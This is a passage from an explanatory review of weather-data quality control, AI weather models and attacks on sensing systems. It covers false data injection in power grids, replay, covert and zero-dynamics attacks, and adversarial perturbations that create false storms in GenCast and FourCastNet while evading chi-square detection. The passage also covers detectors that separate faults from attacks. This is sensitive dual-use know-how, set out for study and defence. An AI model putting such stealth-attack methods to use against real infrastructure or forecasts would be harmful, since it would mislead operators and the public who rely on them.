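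The gain was smaller for Lothar, a storm that had struck a day earlier. The lowest pressure reading was 962.4 hPa, but the older analysis had a minimum of 978.0 hPa. The Huber norm lowered that minimum by only 1.1 hPa, and a finer model grid lowered it by another 2.6 hPa. Most of the gap remained, so strict quality control was not the main reason the analysis underestimated the storm's depth. Over three months of ordinary weather in 2008, the new method improved forecasts slightly in the northern hemisphere and made no clear difference in the southern.

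Relaxing the background check also affected few readings. In late 2008 the old check rejected 0.58% of pressure reports from land stations, and the relaxed one rejected 0.19%. But the share of reports that passed but received less than a quarter of their normal weight rose from 0.11% to 0.42%, so about as many reports as before had little or no influence. The main difference was that more of them could regain influence if nearby reports were consistent with them.

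### Aircraft that reported warm air as cold

One of the few flat tails that Tavolato and Isaksen found came from an honest fault. From March to May 2007, Chinese aircraft reported temperatures above 0 °C with the wrong sign, sending 15 °C as −15 °C, for example. Temperatures below zero were unaffected, so the same aircraft could send correct readings at cruising altitude and false ones as they came in to land.

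The error was always twice the temperature. At 15 °C the reading was 30 °C too low, which any comparison with a reasonable forecast would expose, but at 2 °C it was only 4 °C too low. ECMWF's old background check rejected aircraft temperatures near the ground if they differed from the forecast by more than about 6 °C, so with an accurate forecast the false readings would have passed whenever the air was between 0 and 3 °C. The relaxed limit of about 24 °C would accept false readings at air temperatures up to 12 °C, though the Huber norm would then cut the weight of most of them to less than a quarter.

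The individual checks would not have identified the cause. The clue was that, across many readings, the errors were all in one direction and affected one group of aircraft, while North American aircraft had normal departures over the same months. The affected aircraft shared the error, as the weather stations with repeated figures did in 2008, but the buddy check treats gross errors at different sources as independent.

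### The cost of looser limits

Relaxed limits also let in some bad data. While testing the Huber norm, Tavolato and Isaksen found an Antarctic station whose pressure was wrong by a nearly constant 18 hPa, probably because someone had entered the wrong altitude. At first the background check rejected almost all of its hourly reports. When the departures shrank slightly, a few reports passed. Each had little weight, but their errors were all in the same direction, and few nearby stations could offset them.

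Over the next few analyses, the background forecast moved about 8 hPa towards the false readings. A separate program that corrects constant biases then measured the station's bias against a forecast the station had already distorted. It corrected only half the bias and left an error of about 9 hPa in the analysis. Letting the program correct larger biases solved the problem. Tavolato and Isaksen noticed it only because they could compare the analysis with one made using the old method.

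A similar failure affected real forecasts in May 2023, when cyclone Mocha passed over a buoy in the Bay of Bengal. The pressure should have fallen, but the buoy reported a rise. It had worked well until then, so nothing in its record justified excluding it. Quality control flagged the readings as suspect but still gave them some weight, and because they arrived every hour, their influence added up. One day before landfall, ECMWF's forecast wrongly showed the cyclone weakening. Magnusson, Dahoui and Prates, in *Predicting tropical cyclone Mocha in the Bay of Bengal*, confirmed the cause by rerunning the forecast without the buoy.

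A correct reading of an unexpectedly deep cyclone may also be far from the forecast. A strict limit would have excluded this buoy, but such a limit also excluded the correct readings from France in 1999. In a lecture a week after the landfall, Healy asked whether ECMWF should return to the more conservative method and described the debate as ongoing. ECMWF still uses the Huber norm for conventional observations in the version of its system that went into operation on 12 May 2026.

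### AI systems that read observations directly

Most AI weather models start from an analysis that a centre such as ECMWF has produced from checked data. Some newer systems compute the analysis themselves with a neural network. Their designers keep the plausibility check but drop much of the other checking.

FuXiWeather2, a system from Shanghai (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), keeps the most data of the three systems considered here. It first removes satellite brightness temperatures outside 50 to 350 K. It then estimates the average and spread of each type of reading separately for low, middle and high latitudes, using a method that extreme values barely affect. It discards satellite readings more than 6 standard deviations from the average, and other readings more than 4.

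This screening compares a reading with the usual weather in a broad band of latitude, not with a background forecast for that place and time. Suppose temperatures in a band average 10 °C with a standard deviation of 10 °C. Anything between −30 and 50 °C passes, including a reading of −15 °C when the true temperature is 15 °C. The network also receives a six-hour forecast, so it may learn to give less weight to readings that conflict with the forecast. But forecasters cannot inspect that weight as they can a probability of gross error, because it is implicit in the network.

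Microsoft's Huracan also receives an earlier forecast. *Huracan* (Ni, Weyn and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's quality control as "simple". It removes readings that already carry a bad quality flag, so it depends partly on other people's checks. It also removes brightness temperatures below 100 K or above 400 K. Where several ground stations or balloons fall in the same grid cell, Huracan averages their readings, so a station that is 30 °C wrong shifts the average of two stations by 15 °C.

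NVIDIA's *HealDA* (Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) removes invalid numbers and values outside broad ranges, such as winds above 100 metres per second. Its range for microwave brightness temperatures starts at 0 K, so as written it would accept a reading of absolute zero. HealDA estimates the state of the atmosphere from 24 hours of readings alone, and it doesn't use a background forecast to screen them.

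| | ECMWF | FuXiWeather2 | Huracan | HealDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range check | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other screening | Past record, background forecast | Distance from the average for the latitude band | Existing quality flags | Removal of invalid numbers |
| Background forecast used in the analysis | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weight of a suspect reading | Explicit formula | Learned by the network | Learned by the network | Learned by the network |

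Because HealDA has no background forecast, it lost some accuracy when data went missing. The archive that Gupta and colleagues used for 2022 has gaps in its microwave satellite data, some lasting a month. During these gaps, HealDA's errors grew by about 5 to 10% for most quantities and fluctuated more for geopotential, which describes the height of pressure levels. Gupta and colleagues note that a background forecast would have carried over information from earlier readings. The increase was still modest, and it probably helped that HealDA receives a map of where readings are missing. The map does not mark false readings, so this result does not show how well HealDA would handle them.

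Huracan's results suggest that a system can screen its data lightly and still forecast well on average. Huracan matched or beat ECMWF's ensemble forecasts on 80.2% of the combinations of quantity and lead time that Ni and colleagues tested. Gupta and colleagues object that the comparison scored each system against its own analysis, which can make a system with smoother fields look as much as a day better than it is. Even a fair average would be a poor test for faults like the Mocha buoy's, because one bad reading in one storm hardly changes a score for the whole world over many dates.

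### The assumption behind the checks

All of these methods assume that errors do not change in response to the checks. ECMWF used departures from 2006 and 2007 to design the quality control it introduced in 2009. This makes sense only if instruments keep failing in much the same way after the limits change. That is a safe assumption for honest faults, since accepting departures of 7 hPa does not make a pressure sensor more likely to be wrong by that amount. A neural network relies on the same assumption when it learns from past readings how much weight to give each source.

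The gross-error formula also assumes that errors are honest. Its prior comes from past failures, and its flat curve treats gross errors of any size in the range as equally likely. In the worked example, 60% of gross errors are larger than 4 units and lose most of their weight. Someone falsifying readings could keep every error close to 3 units, where the departure multiplied by its weight is largest.

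## Why can an attacker get past checks built for faults?

An attacker who falsifies a single reading has to keep the error small, but one who controls several readings can introduce a much larger error if the readings agree with each other. Suppose two pipes carrying 10 and 20 litres of water per second join into one, and each of the three pipes has a flow meter. The meters read 10, 20 and 30, and the third reading should always equal the sum of the first two. Two readings are enough to work out the flows, so the extra one can be used to check them.

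Now the first meter develops a fault and reads 12. The first two readings add up to 32, but the third is still 30. Monitoring software typically calculates the flows that best fit all three readings, which here are 11.33 and 19.33. Each reading then has a residual of plus or minus 0.67, so the software can detect that something is wrong. It can't identify which meter is wrong, because a fault that made the second meter read 22, or the third read 28, would leave the same residuals.

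An attacker who controls the first and third meters can send 12, 20 and 32. Flows of 12 and 20 fit these readings exactly, so the residuals are zero. Readings of 110, 20 and 130 would also pass, unless a separate check ruled out such large flows.

Two faulty meters would produce this pattern only if both were wrong by the same amount in the same direction. That is unlikely when the faults are independent, but a shared cause can also make wrong readings agree. For example, if a program mistakenly multiplies every reading by 1.1, the meters show 11, 22 and 33. Faults therefore get past this check occasionally, but an attacker with access to the right meters can do so every time.

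Agreement between stations can mislead weather forecasters in the same way. The buddy check treats an unusual reading as more reliable if a neighbouring station matches it, and someone who controls both stations can supply that match.

### False data in a power grid

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, worked out the general form of this attack. Grid operators use power meters to estimate quantities such as voltage angles, which determine how much power flows along each line. In a simplified model, the readings depend on these quantities through

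z = Hx + e

where z is the list of m meter readings, x is the list of n unknown quantities and e is the meters' noise. H is a table of numbers that gives the contribution of each unknown to each reading. For the three flow meters, its rows are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). For a power grid, it depends on which lines connect which places and on the lines' electrical properties.

The control centre calculates the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings. It then measures the overall size of the residual z − Hx̂ and raises an alarm if this exceeds a threshold. An attacker who wants to shift the estimate by an error c adds a = Hc to the readings. The estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the new residual is

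(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The false readings leave the same residual that the unaltered readings would have left, including the noise. In the example with flow meters, the attacker wants to shift the first flow by 2 and leave the second unchanged, so c is (2, 0) and Hc is (2, 0, 2). A stricter threshold does not help, because the false readings pass whenever the unaltered ones would have passed.

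Power engineers already knew that several related bad readings could confuse their software, and had developed methods for finding them. But Liu and colleagues point out that all of these methods relied on the same residual test to detect bad readings, so they never started searching for the bad meters if the test found nothing.

The attacker needs to know H and either control enough meters or alter their readings on the way to the control centre. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that both requirements are hard to meet, since power companies usually keep the details of their grids secret. They proved that controlling any m − n + 1 meters is enough. That is two of the three flow meters, but more than 800 of the 1,122 meters in their largest test grid, which has 300 buses (connection points).

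An attacker who can choose the meters needs far fewer, because each meter depends on only a few nearby quantities. In simulations of the 300-bus grid, 10 meters were usually enough to put a chosen error into one chosen quantity, and four were enough to cause an undetected error somewhere in the grid. An attacker limited to a random 30% of the meters could find a working attack about 60% of the time in this grid, but only about 10% of the time in a 118-bus grid.

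All of these results come from simulations with a linear model, but the equations for a real alternating-current grid are nonlinear, so an attacker who relies on the linear model will get the readings slightly wrong. If the attacker's table is off by 5% and the third flow meter gets an extra 1.9 instead of 2, the mismatch of 0.1 would probably disappear in the noise. For a false flow of 100, the same 5% error leaves a mismatch of 5, which the software could easily notice. The attacker therefore needs a more accurate model to distort the estimate by a larger amount without being detected.

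Operators can also protect some of the meters from tampering. If they protect the first two flow meters, those readings determine x and y, and any false reading from the third will conflict with those values. In general, the protected meters must be enough to determine every unknown, which requires at least as many meters as unknowns. For the 300-bus grid, that means about 300 meters.

### Attacks on systems that change over time

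The residual test above compares readings from a single moment. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) calls this type of detector a static monitor and shows that it cannot detect any attack on the equipment itself. For example, if someone secretly drains a tank, all the level sensors will correctly show less water, so their readings will still agree.

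A dynamic monitor also uses a model of how the plant changes. If a pump should raise the water in a tank by 10 cm an hour, a jump of 50 cm in one hour contradicts the model, even if a second sensor shows the same jump. The attacker has to make the whole history of readings fit the model, which is much harder.

It is still possible in some cases. According to Pasqualetti and colleagues, an attack is undetectable if

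y(x₁, a, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) at every time t

An attack a on a plant that starts in state x₁ can produce sensor readings that always equal those the plant would produce from some starting state x₂ without an attack. The readings then fit a normal history of the plant, so no detector that relies on them and the plant model can raise a justified alarm. This condition applies to linear models without noise. Noise helps the attacker because small mismatches can then also go undetected.

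In a replay attack, the attacker records the sensors while the tank is steady, then plays the recording in a loop while draining the tank. The replayed readings satisfy the equation, at least approximately, because the plant produced them under normal conditions. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) points out that the attacker needs no model of the plant, only the ability to record and replace the readings. But if the operator changes the pump speed, the replayed readings will not respond. Replaying only some of the sensors is also risky for the attacker, because the others may show what is happening.

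In a covert attack, the attacker changes both the commands to the plant and the readings that come back. Suppose the attacker makes the pump raise the water level by an extra 5 cm an hour, then subtracts 5 cm from the level reading after one hour, 10 cm after two and 15 cm after three. Unlike a recording, these readings still respond correctly when the operator changes the pump speed, because the attacker removes only the effect of the extra water. But the attacker has to know the plant very well. If they don't know that the tank narrows towards the top, for instance, the extra water will raise the level by more than they subtract.

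A zero-dynamics attack changes the commands sent to equipment without tampering with the sensors. It works on equipment that responds to a command in two conflicting ways, so that each new command can cancel the delayed effect of the last one. In a steam boiler, for example, cold feedwater makes the level gauge dip before it rises.

In a simplified example, each unit of extra command raises a sensor reading by 1 at the next step and lowers it by 2 at the step after that. The attacker sends extra commands of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, doubling each time. The second command raises the reading by 0.02 just as the delayed effect of the first lowers it by 0.02. After an initial rise of 0.01, the reading looks normal, yet by the eleventh step the extra command has grown to 10.24. In general, the extra command at step k is gνᵏ, where g (0.01 here) sets its initial size and direction and ν (2 here) is a number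 that depends on the plant. In plants where ν is between −1 and 1, the commands that stay hidden shrink over time and do little harm.

*Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (Xue, Shen and colleagues, 2025) groups all three as "kernel attacks". In each case, the controller's commands and the readings it receives are consistent with the plant model, so the residual stays at or near zero. A fault usually disturbs the residual because nothing adjusts the other signals to hide it. When a tank leaks, for example, an accurate level sensor shows the loss of water.

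| Attack | What the attacker changes | What the attacker needs | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False data injection | Several readings | Knowledge of how the readings depend on each other | Protected meters, or errors in the attacker's model |
| Replay | Readings, preferably all of them | Old recordings | A change in commands or conditions since the recording |
| Covert | Commands and readings | A full model of the plant | Errors in the model, or a sensor outside the attacker's control |
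| Zero-dynamics | Commands | An exact model of a plant with the right weakness | The initial blip, or a sensor in a different place |

Attackers often don't need perfect stealth. In what Teixeira and colleagues call a bias injection attack, the attacker gradually introduces a constant error small enough to keep the residual below the alarm threshold. For example, to reach an error of 10 units, the attacker might close a tenth of the remaining gap at each step, so the error would be 1.0, then 1.9, then 2.7. This could look like a drifting sensor to the operator. Teixeira and colleagues also note that operators may mistake a deliberate blockage of data for a poor network connection.

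A perfectly stealthy attack avoids the question of fault or attack altogether. There is no alarm, so nobody has an anomaly to explain.

### False extremes in an AI weather model

An attacker can also target the AI model that uses the data, by making changes that are small enough to pass as noise but strongly affect the model. Imgrund and colleagues tested their attack on GenCast, which predicts the weather in 12-hour steps from two successive gridded states of the atmosphere. They used weather data from 2022 and tried to create false extremes of wind, temperature and rainfall at 100 locations.

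Imgrund and colleagues limited how much they could change each variable. Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026), who later reran the attack, report in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* that the limit was 0.07 in normalised units. The changes to a variable could therefore have a standard deviation of up to about 7% of the variable's own. For a temperature with a standard deviation of 20 °C, that is 1.4 °C. Within this limit, Imgrund and colleagues could produce false hurricanes, heatwaves and intense rain.

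They then tried to detect the changes with a chi-square test, which adds up the squared residuals, each divided by its normal variance, and raises an alarm if the total is too large to be noise. Even under conditions that favoured the defender, the test caught only 3.07% of the attacks on wind, 2.96% of those on temperature and 0.20% of those on precipitation. An alarm that went off at random 3% of the time would do about as well on wind and temperature, and better on precipitation. A chi-square test mainly measures whether the changes are too large, so a test that looked for unnatural patterns might do better.

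Ueyama and colleagues found some patterns that such a test might use. They were studying whether small interventions could reduce extreme rain, and used a version of the GenCast attack for comparison. In their data on 219 extreme rainfall events from 2022, the attack cut the predicted rain in the target areas by 95% on average, and none of these areas still had extreme rain in the altered forecasts.

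In some cases the rain vanished from the forecast, whereas a realistic intervention would have moved some of it to neighbouring areas. The temperature and wind changes were also largest high in the atmosphere, although heavy rain mostly forms lower down. GenCast's internal calculations differed sharply from those for the real weather.

This doesn't amount to a working detector. Ueyama and colleagues compared GenCast's internal calculations for tampered data with those for the untampered data, which a defender would not have. Their version of the attack also changed only temperature and wind at one time step, so the original attack may leave different traces. Once attackers know about a new check, they can add it to the limits their changes have to meet.

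### Could this happen to a real forecast?

An attacker who hacked a satellite would control only its observations, not the grid that Imgrund and colleagues altered. The false observations would have to pass the quality checks, and would then be weighed against readings from other sources. Assimilation would also spread their influence over a wider area. The attack requires precise changes to the grid, which an attacker might not be able to produce by falsifying observations.

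Imgrund and colleagues compare the small share of data they changed to tampering with a single satellite. Forecasts rely on nearly a hundred satellites and many other sources, run by different countries, so an attacker has many possible targets. This is a good argument that someone could falsify enough data, but it does not show that data from one satellite could produce the required changes on the grid.

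False observations can get through assimilation, as the faulty buoy's did during cyclone Mocha. But the buoy's errors were accidental, and deliberately creating a particular false storm in a chosen place would be much harder.

Some newer models, including Aardvark Weather and ECMWF's GraphDOP, learn to forecast directly from observations, according to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026). *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) describes this as removing the dependence on the assimilation pipeline. Skipping assimilation could also remove an obstacle for attackers, but these models take in different data from GenCast, so the attack would need to be tested on them separately.

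Imgrund and colleagues also assumed full access to the model, because the attacker needs to calculate how each input affects the forecast. This is realistic for GenCast, since Google has published its weights (the numbers the model learned in training). Ueyama and colleagues, who work outside Google in Japan, needed only 14.1 seconds to compute the attack for each event.

If a weather service kept its model private, an attacker would have to compute the changes on a public model and hope that they also worked on the private one. Ueyama and colleagues tried something similar by feeding changes computed for GenCast into GraphCast, another Google model. GraphCast then predicted less rain in their examples from India and Brazil, but in the Japanese example the reduction was too small. Changes computed on one model can therefore work on another, but an attacker could not rely on this.

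An attacker would probably also have to keep tampering. Forecasting centres produce new forecasts several times a day from new observations, so a false storm would tend to disappear from the next forecast. Meteorologists might also notice that other models did not predict it. Someone with lasting access to a data feed could compute new changes for each forecast, and the 14 seconds of computing time would hardly be an obstacle. But an attacker who wanted to influence a bet or a market price might need only one false forecast.

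Ueyama and colleagues did not test how a physics-based model would respond to the altered data, so this remains unclear. They explain that such models need a starting state in which the variables are in physical balance. Changes that upset this balance may die away quickly. If so, comparing an AI forecast with a physics-based one would be a useful check.

### Tests on other weather models

In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a method called WAAPO to attack FourCastNet, an earlier AI model from NVIDIA. Like Imgrund and colleagues, they had full access to the model and changed the gridded state directly. They made a 24-hour forecast resemble the weather of four days later, even when they changed only the surface temperature, one of 20 variables.

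The attack was less successful when Arif and colleagues restricted the changes to part of South America. The forecast for the region changed but did not match their target. They suggest that FourCastNet mixes information between neighbouring areas, which would dilute a local change.

Arif and colleagues describe their changes as hard to perceive and smaller than random noise that FourCastNet tolerates. They measured total size, by which the regional attack was 10.5% as large as the noise and the global attack on surface temperature was 56.5% as large. However, the noise affected all 20 variables everywhere, whereas the regional attack affected one variable in about 6% of the grid. Where the regional attack changed the temperature, its changes were on average about twice as large as the noise, and the global attack's were about two and a half times as large. A check on surface temperature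 alone might therefore detect these changes. Arif and colleagues did not test a detector, so their evidence for stealth is weaker than the GenCast study's.

Attackers are also limited in what they can make a model predict. Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, tried to redirect cyclones in GraphCast's forecasts. Their attack performed well overall, but it sometimes failed because the track they wanted was too far from the original. In other cases, they could specify a false forecast that would give that track, but no permitted change to the inputs would make GraphCast produce it.

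AI weather models react differently to random noise, which suggests that some may also be easier to attack than others. *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026) compares six of them. Microsoft's Aurora tended to remove the noise and return to realistic weather, while the noise severely disturbed the predictions of GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS. But FourCastNet also tolerated random noise and was still vulnerable to carefully chosen changes, so Aurora's stability does not prove that it would resist an attack.

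In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models*, Froelich and Engelke (2026) put these attacks to constructive use by generating tropical cyclones in the models.

None of these studies passed false observations through a working assimilation system. A forecasting centre could do this safely by adding false satellite readings to a copy of old data and rerunning the analysis and forecast.

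## What can the readings alone show about the cause?

A strange pattern in the readings is evidence of an attack only if attacks produce it more often than faults do. Even then, a fault may be the better explanation, because faults are so much more common. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines these two considerations:

odds of attack to fault = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio

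The base-rate odds are the number of attacks per fault before anyone looks at the pattern. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the pattern if there is an attack divided by its probability if there is a fault.

Suppose a plant has 1,000 faults for every attack, and a certain pattern appears in 50% of attacks but only 0.5% of faults. The likelihood ratio is 100, so when the pattern appears, the odds of an attack are 1/1,000 × 100, or 1 to 10, and a fault is still ten times more likely. The gross-error formula in weather forecasting works the same way, but it compares an error with normal noise rather than comparing two causes of an error.

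Striking evidence can still have a likelihood ratio close to 1 when comparing manipulation with accidental heating. The drop in humidity at the Paris airport was evidence of real heat, but heat from a repair crew's equipment would have caused it as readily as heat from a bettor's hairdryer.

### Why the base rate is so uncertain

An operator can estimate how often sensors fail from maintenance records. Attacks are much harder to count, because some are mistaken for breakdowns and victims have reasons not to report them. For their oilfield simulation, Aljumaily and colleagues assumed that 5% of episodes contained a fault and 2% an attack, figures they call illustrative. They also tried attack rates from 0.5% to 10%.

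The rate of attacks can also change suddenly, because people attack when they have something to gain. Hardly anyone had a reason to heat the Paris thermometer until bets depended on its readings, so decades of genuine readings would have been little help in estimating the risk in April 2026. Suppose the base-rate odds of an attack versus a fault at such a station rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. The same pattern of readings that left a fault ten times as likely as an attack would now make an attack ten times as likely as a fault. When Polymarket switched to Le Bourget, much of the motive for tampering presumably moved there too.

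Fault rates also change, for instance as equipment ages, but not because a fault has become profitable. An operator therefore needs a base rate of manipulation for this sensor at this time. That rate depends on who would benefit from a false reading, which the readings themselves do not show.

### The best that any test can do

The likelihood ratio is uncertain too, because attackers can choose which patterns to produce. Suppose that faults and attacks at some plant produce three patterns in these proportions:

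| Pattern | Share of faults | Share of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Slow drift | 60% | 20% |
| Sudden jump | 30% | 30% |
| Repeat of old readings | 10% | 50% |

A test that treats only repeats as attacks mislabels 10% of faults as attacks and misses 50% of attacks. If it treats jumps as attacks too, it mislabels 40% of faults and misses 20% of attacks. The two error rates add up to 60% in both cases, and no other test on these patterns has a lower total.

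A standard result in statistics gives this minimum. Let P(A) be the probability that a fault produces one of the patterns in a set A, and Q(A) the probability that an attack does. A test that treats the patterns in A as attacks wrongly accuses a share P(A) of faults and misses a share 1 − Q(A) of attacks. Therefore

false accusations + missed attacks = 1 − [Q(A) − P(A)] ≥ 1 − TV

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest value that Q(A) − P(A) can take for any set of patterns. One can calculate it by adding up the differences between the two columns, ignoring their signs, and halving the total. Here that is half of 40% + 0% + 40%, or 40%, so the errors must add up to at least 60%.

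If the attacker switches to 60% drifts, 30% jumps and 10% repeats, the distance falls to zero and the two error rates add up to at least 100%. A test that mistakes 5% of faults for attacks will then catch at most 5% of attacks, which is no better than flagging cases at random. This limit applies to neural networks as well as simple thresholds. A longer record can help only if the imitation is imperfect, because small differences then accumulate.

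In the oilfield simulation, the classifier that Aljumaily and colleagues trained correctly labelled only 48% of the six-hour periods with a drifting sensor and 57% of those in which an attacker slowly ramped up a reading. The classifier did much better on stuck sensors (100%) and replay attacks (95%), which leave more distinctive patterns.

The distance also depends on which readings the test includes. An attacker who perfectly imitates a fault in one sensor may still produce the wrong pattern in another. Qadeer, Murguia and colleagues demonstrated something similar in *Multistage Downstream Attack Detection in a Cyber Physical System*, using a real water-treatment test plant where one tank feeds the next. They falsified the first tank's level reading by slightly too little for that tank's detectors to notice. The second tank's detectors still raised an alarm because they used a model that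 linked the two levels.

The attacker in this experiment knew all about the first tank's detectors but changed only one reading. Someone who also adjusted the second tank's reading might have gone unnoticed. Qadeer and colleagues did not compare attacks with faults, and a badly drifting level sensor could disrupt the same model.

### What imitation costs the attacker

In *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems in the Presence of Transient Sensor Faults* (2017), Park, Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can disguise an attack as a fault however faults are defined, but add that the disguise limits what the attacker can do. Suppose a healthy thermometer is wrong by more than 5 °C in one reading out of 1,000. An attacker who imitates it perfectly can also send only one such reading in 1,000, and so can't make every afternoon look more than 5 °C too warm without giving up the disguise.

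How much protection this gives depends on which fault the attacker imitates. An attacker who imitates a brief glitch does little damage, but one who imitates a permanently broken sensor can do as much damage as a real broken sensor would, until someone replaces it.

An attacker can also choose when a false reading occurs. A single false peak could settle a bet, even if such peaks were no more frequent than before. Only someone who compared the readings with the betting record would notice the timing.

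### Separating brief errors from lasting ones

*Sensor Attack Detection in the Presence of Transient Faults* (Park, Ivanov and colleagues, 2015) introduced a detector that distinguishes brief errors from lasting ones. It applies to several sensors that measure the same quantity, such as a vehicle's speed. Satellite navigation may fail briefly in a tunnel, and a wheel sensor reads too high when the wheel slips on snow. The detector should ignore such episodes and raise an alarm when the errors persist.

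Each sensor has a transient fault model with three numbers. The error bound ε is the furthest a good reading may be from the true value. The other two, e and w, allow at most e bad readings in any w consecutive readings. If e is 2 and w is 10, for example, a healthy sensor may exceed its error bound at most twice in any ten consecutive readings.

The detector does not know the true speed, so it cannot count bad readings directly. Instead, it compares sensors in pairs. Two readings conflict if

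|y₁ − y₂| > ε₁ + ε₂

because no true speed could then be within both error bounds. At least one of the readings must be bad, though the conflict does not reveal which.

For a window of 10, Park and colleagues gave their vehicle's satellite-navigation sensor an error bound of 0.295 m/s and its left wheel sensor a bound of 0.229 m/s, and allowed each 2 bad readings. Readings of 1.60 and 1.02 m/s from the two sensors conflict because they differ by 0.58 m/s, which is more than the sum of the bounds, 0.524 m/s.

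One conflict is not enough for an alarm. If a healthy sensor can give at most two bad readings in ten, two healthy sensors could be wrong at different moments and conflict four times. A fifth conflict means that at least one sensor has exceeded its limit, so the detector raises an alarm. If the limit were five bad readings each, two healthy sensors could conflict in all ten readings, so the detector could never raise an alarm.

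Identifying the compromised sensor requires a third sensor and an assumption about how many sensors an attacker could control. Suppose the satellite sensor also has five conflicts with the right wheel sensor. If at most one sensor is compromised, it must be the satellite sensor, because otherwise both wheel sensors would have to be compromised.

Some manufacturers supply such limits. Park and colleagues estimated theirs from 2,400 readings per sensor, collected in four minutes as the vehicle drove at 1 m/s over grass, asphalt and snow. For each window length and error bound, they found the largest number of bad readings in any window. As the bound shrinks, this number rises slowly at first and then steeply, once ordinary noise starts to count as an error. They set the limits where the rise turns steep.

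### The results on the ground vehicle

Park and colleagues then recorded 17 more drives of about 50 seconds, with ten readings a second, and added false values to one sensor's recorded data. One attack added a constant 0.8 m/s, and another added a random amount between 0 and 0.8 m/s. In the third, called the greedy attack, the attacker knew the other sensors' readings and chose values that made the vehicle's speed estimate as uncertain as possible. They also tested an older method, interval fusion, which flags any sensor whose reading is inconsistent with the combined range of the others at a single moment.

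| Detector | False alarms | Constant error detected | Random error detected | Greedy attack detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval fusion | 0.06% | 62.7% | 4.9% | 0% |
| Window of 10 | 0.64% | 99.7% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Window of 50 | 0% | 100% | 93.3% | 0% |
| Window of 200 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

These are percentages of tests, and the detector runs a new test with every reading, so a false-alarm rate of 0.64% means one false alarm every 16 seconds on average. Park and colleagues proved that the method never raises a false alarm if the fault models are correct. The models for the shortest window must therefore have been slightly wrong, because the four minutes of driving used to build them did not include the sensors' worst performance.

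The error bounds explain most of the other results. With a window of 10 readings, only errors above about 0.52 m/s cause conflicts when the wheel sensors are accurate. About a third of the random errors are that large, so a window has three or four conflicts, fewer than the five needed for an alarm. With a window of 200, the bounds are tighter, so errors above about 0.31 m/s cause conflicts. The random attack then causes about 120 conflicts per window, far more than the 47 needed for an alarm.

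The same arithmetic shows how large an error an attacker can introduce while staying hidden. With the shorter window, an attacker could keep the satellite reading 0.5 m/s too high indefinitely without causing a conflict. That error is half the vehicle's speed in the training drives. The longer window reduces it to about 0.3 m/s. The attacker can also introduce larger errors, but only occasionally.

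The detector was useless against the greedy attack. Its best detection rate, 0.48%, was lower than its false-alarm rate. Park and colleagues also simulated 200 systems, each with 15 sensors, seven of which were under attack. Some versions of the detector caught some greedy attacks in these simulations. They suggest that an attacker finds it harder to avoid conflicts with so many other sensors. However, the simulated sensors had the same fault models as the three on the vehicle, so this was not an independent test on different equipment.

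The detector separates errors by how long they last, so it cannot generally tell attacks from faults. If damage makes the satellite sensor permanently read 0.8 m/s too high, its readings are the same as under the constant attack, and the detector raises the same alarm. It raises no alarm when an attacker sends two false readings in ten. Park and colleagues acknowledge this by defining a sensor as attacked if it ever exceeds its limits, for whatever reason.

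In *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS*, Ahmed and colleagues criticise the 2015 version for ignoring attackers who imitate brief faults and for requiring several sensors of the same quantity. The 2017 version answers the first criticism by limiting the damage such attackers can do, without trying to detect them, but it still requires several sensors of the same quantity.

### Classifiers trained on faults and attacks

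A classifier can learn to distinguish faults from attacks using labelled examples of each. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Approach for Detection of Physical Faults and Cyber Attacks*, did this for a simulated pair of factory motors. The faults were worn bearings and short circuits in the windings. The attackers falsified signals in the motor controllers to imitate these faults, so that older fault detectors would raise false alarms and stop production.

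The imitation was imperfect because a worn bearing makes the shaft vibrate and changes the motor's electrical properties, whereas the attacker changes only the controller's inputs and actions. The supply current therefore differed slightly between the fault and the attack. Yang and colleagues measured this current where both motors draw their power, using sensors that could be kept off the vulnerable network, and split the signal into its frequencies. They then combined the votes of four standard classifiers to identify the cause.

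The vote classified 95.5% of the test samples correctly. It labelled 96% of attack samples as attacks and 3% as faults, and 95% of fault samples as faults and 4% as attacks. An "attack" label is therefore 24 times as likely under an attack as under a fault. But if faults are 1,000 times as common as attacks, the vote will label about 42 faults as attacks for every attack it labels correctly.

The test was also fairly easy. Yang and colleagues generated 12,800 samples from 128 scenarios, an average of 100 each, and randomly set aside 20% for testing, so almost every scenario would have supplied samples for both training and testing. The score shows that the classifiers can recognise new samples from familiar scenarios, but not how they would handle an unfamiliar fault or attack.

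In *Faults and Cyber Attacks Detection in Critical Infrastructures*, Soupionis, Ntalampiras and Giannopoulos studied a simulated power grid with nine connection points. Their method predicts the voltage at each point from data elsewhere in the grid and compares the pattern of prediction errors with patterns from past faults and attacks. It missed 2.7% of faults, 1% of attacks that blocked data and 2.3% of attacks that replaced it with genuine data from another time. The false-positive rates were higher, from 6.1% to 10.1%.

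Soupionis and colleagues chose events that are easy to tell apart. During the faults, the voltage dropped to almost zero for a fifth of a second. When an attacker blocked the data, the control centre kept the last value it had received. A sensor stuck at its last value would look much the same, but the study did not include this fault.

*Improving security and resilience of Cyber Physical Systems*, a poster by Orizio and Provan, reports that combining a physical model with a neural network raised the success rate from 10% to 90% on a simulated chemical plant. The poster does not break this figure down by cause, so it is weak evidence about whether the method can tell attacks from faults.

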